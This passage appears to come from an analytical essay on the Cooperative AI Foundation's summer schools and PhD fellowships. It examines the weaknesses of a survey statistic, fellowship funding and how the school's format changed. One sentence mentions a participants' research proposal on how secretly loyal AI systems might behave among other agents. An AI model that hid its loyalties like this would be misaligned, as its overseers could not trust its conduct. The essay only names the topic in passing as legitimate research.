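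The smallest group that could produce a figure rounding to 74% is 19 people, 14 of whom would have said yes. So between 14 and 34 people reported more motivation.

The response rate matters because people who enjoyed an event are often more willing to fill in its survey. If 31 of the 46 participants had answered and 23 of them had said yes, the result would also be 74%. The true share could then be from 50%, if none of the other 15 had become more motivated, to 83%, if all of them had.

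The figure would be hard to interpret even if everyone had responded, because it counts someone who felt slightly more motivated the same as someone who dropped another career plan. It may also exclude some of the most committed people, who had little room to become more motivated. The group probably included several such people, since the Cooperative AI Foundation's form required all applicants to explain their interest in cooperative AI. Some of the other 26% may therefore have been the most likely to enter the field.

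People also tend to give generous ratings just after an enjoyable course. A second survey a year later would show whether the motivation lasted, but CAIF has not reported one.

The survey had no comparison group. Some attendees were about to start a PhD in a related subject and might have become more interested in the field over the summer anyway. CAIF could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, and check how many in each group later worked in the field.

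One year's applicants would be too few for this comparison. If 10 of 20 people just above the line entered the field and 6 of 20 just below it did, chance could easily explain the gap. If the numbers were 40 of 80 and 24 of 80, chance would be a much less likely explanation, but CAIF would need about four years of schools to have that many applicants near the line.

The published figure also doesn't measure whether the school built participants' knowledge and skills, which was one of its main goals. CAIF has published no test results and no figure for how much participants thought they had learned.

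### Effects that take years

Tilli writes that most of CAIF's work takes years to have a measurable effect, so the impact report mainly covers activities and the reasons for expecting them to help. The accounts similarly list the year's work in a table, which marks the summer school as "Complete" and links it to the goal of strengthening the cooperative AI community.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) considers an event successful if it runs smoothly, leads to productive discussion and strengthens the field. It judges this through review meetings and surveys about participants' experience and the event's outcomes. The summer school survey therefore probably had more questions than the one CAIF reported. CAIF may have picked the motivation result because it was the most relevant to careers, or because it was among the best results.

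This is fairly normal for a summer school. AI-SCORE, a school in Maryland that brought together AI and operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources), ran for the first time three weeks before CAIF's. *Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (2025) cites the participants' high level of engagement and the solutions they proposed as evidence that the school met its goals, whereas CAIF published a number.

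The argument for waiting to judge the school's results was strong in March 2025, only nine months after it took place, but is weaker now. A student who began a PhD in autumn 2024 is in the third year and has probably settled on a thesis topic, so the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) could count how many attendees chose cooperative AI. CAIF intended the impact report to begin a yearly comparison of results with expectations, but as of 9 September 2026 its blog listed no second impact report. The blog had recaps of the 2025 and 2026 schools but not of the 2024 one.

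### Attendees and the PhD fellowship

CAIF's PhD fellowship is an obvious place to look for former attendees. It was for people who had started a PhD or were about to, and applications closed on 14 October 2024, sixteen weeks after the school ended. The fellowship offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition fees, according to *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*, a notice on the EA Forum.

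CAIF chose 16 fellows. Eight "scholars" received the full funding package, and eight "affiliates" received other benefits. The accounts record £278,142 for the fellowships in 2024. If all of that went to the scholars, each received about £35,000 ($44,000).

Sources disagree on the number of applicants. The accounts and Tilli's summary both give 150, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives 177. The higher number fits better with the next round, when 240 people applied. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* calls that a 35% rise, whereas a rise from 150 would be 60%. If 177 people applied, the foundation accepted about one in 11.

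None of the 16 fellows' biographies mentions attending the 2024 school. This is weak evidence that no attendee won a fellowship, because the biographies are short and a researcher might well leave out a four-day course. One fellow, Rachel Freedman, lectured at the school. Another, Karim Abdel Sadek, had worked on unsupervised environment design under Michael Dennis, who also lectured there. According to the biography, that work was part of an internship at another research group, so the two may have met independently of the school.

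Even finding an attendee among the fellows would prove little. If ten attendees had applied and succeeded at the same rate as other applicants, about one would have become a fellow on average. Attendees might also do better than average because CAIF selected for interest in cooperative AI in both programmes.

Several fellows already had other ties to the field, according to their biographies in the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement. Chandler Smith was a research engineer at the foundation. Hannah Erlebach had helped create Welfare Diplomacy, a test of cooperation between language models. Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker belonged to a cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and Nathaniel Sauerberg had been a visiting scholar there.

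CAIF also supports junior researchers through other organisations. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, it spent $34,147 in 2024–25 on places for two people, including the fellow Zora Che, at MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors. Because there are many ways into the field, a former attendee's later career would be little evidence of the school's effect unless that person explained what difference it had made.

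Neither the accounts nor Tilli's summary mentions a paper, job or collaboration that grew out of the 2024 school. Some probably exist, since 46 people with similar interests spent four days together, but CAIF has not published a list of attendees that outsiders could use to check.

The fellowship has since become less generous. For 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) chose 14 fellows and reserved living-cost support, worth up to $40,000 a year, for the top 1% of applicants, which would be two or three people. The next round, open until 20 December 2026, offers no living stipends or tuition fees, so students who leave the summer school wanting to do a PhD will have to find their main funding elsewhere. Fellows will instead get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, according to CAIF's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. CAIF says it tries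 to improve the fellowship each year using fellows' feedback, but it does not link the end of stipends to that feedback.

### From an introduction to an advanced course

CAIF changed the school considerably over the next two years:

| | 2024, Santa Cruz | 2025, Marlow | 2026, Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attendance** | 46 | Over 65 | 45 |
| **Purpose** | A firm grounding in the field | A firm grounding in the field | Advanced work for people already in the field |
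| **Entry** | CV and two short answers | Application judged on five criteria | Written work, then usually a full application by invitation |
| **Main activities** | Lectures and a chance to share work | Lectures, team projects, posters and career sessions | Lectures and posters, with the second half for team projects |

The 2024 column relies mostly on what the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) advertised, so that year's school may also have included posters or group exercises. Career workshops are a clearer change, since CAIF advertised them for 2025 but not for 2024.

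In Marlow, participants gave short talks on their research and worked in teams on set problems. These included how to evaluate the traits that affect whether an AI agent cooperates, and gradual disempowerment, the risk that people slowly lose their say as AI takes over decisions. Each speaker also held office hours. *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (Chacon-Chamorro, 2025), a participant's account, describes much the same programme, with lectures, one-to-one meetings, two days of poster sessions and a final practical challenge.

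The lectures seem to have covered more of the basics than in 2024. Vincent Conitzer introduced the foundations of cooperative AI and explained how cooperation between AI agents can differ from cooperation between people. Hammond gave advice on doing useful research and avoiding common mistakes.

CAIF also used Pol.is, an online tool in which people propose statements and vote on one another's. According to CAIF's recap, participants broadly agreed that AI systems should be cautiously cooperative rather than too trusting, but were divided on whether such systems will need explicit rules about when to cooperate. Without votes at both the start and end of the school, these results can't show whether the teaching changed anyone's mind.

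The 2026 school made a bigger change by requiring applicants to submit something they had written in the previous two years on cooperative AI or a closely related topic. This could be a published paper, a research proposal or a substantial blog post, but CAIF excluded work that seemed mainly AI-generated. It then invited selected people to complete a full application, and could offer exceptional candidates a place immediately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2026* directs people without suitable writing to the online course.

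Reviewers can learn much more from a writing sample than from the short answers of 2024, but requiring one favours people who have already had the time and guidance to produce research. Students who could have won a place in 2024 by showing interest and promise would usually have had to begin with the online course in 2026. The school thus shifted away from bringing people into the field and towards helping those already in it.

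Claude Formanek and Nathaniel Sauerberg, both from the first fellowship cohort, attended the Toronto school 19 months after CAIF announced their fellowships. Formanek won the prize for best poster. Sauerberg shared the prize for best project with Alessandro Veneri and two fellows from the second cohort, Matīss Apinis and Akash Agrawal.

Teams spent the second half of the week developing research proposals. Tilli taught them to explain how a project would achieve its intended effect, and Hammond covered research methods. The teams then examined their ideas for weaknesses. The Cooperative AI Foundation's recap mentions one proposal about how secretly loyal AI systems might behave among other agents, and another about how well language models can work out people's preferences when voting on their behalf.

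The winning team studied agents that bargain once without knowing everything about each other. It asked whether changing what the agents know could produce a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves no one worse off however the agents would have played. Suppose the two fishing companies' agents negotiate over the lake, and failed talks lead to a price war costing each company £4,000. If the owners agree to replace the price war with a short closure of the lake that costs each company £1,000, and the agents bargain exactly as before, neither company can end up worse off.

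But a milder penalty might make the agents more stubborn. Each company loses £400 on average if talks fail 10% of the time under the threat of a price war, but £500 if they fail half the time under the milder threat of a closure. The change is therefore safe only if the owners can keep it from altering how the agents bargain.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has not attributed any of the school's changes to feedback from 2024. It says it uses a two-stage application because places are limited and it needs to maintain quality. It does credit changes in its grant programme to what it learned in 2024. CAIF also reviews its events and surveys participants, so feedback may well have influenced the school, but career sessions and project work are common enough that CAIF could have added them without feedback.

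The new format also calls for different measures of success. The 2024 question about motivation to enter cooperative AI would be less informative for people who already work in the field. A better test would be how many of the Toronto teams carry out their proposals. CAIF published its recap less than a month after the school, which was too early to know this.
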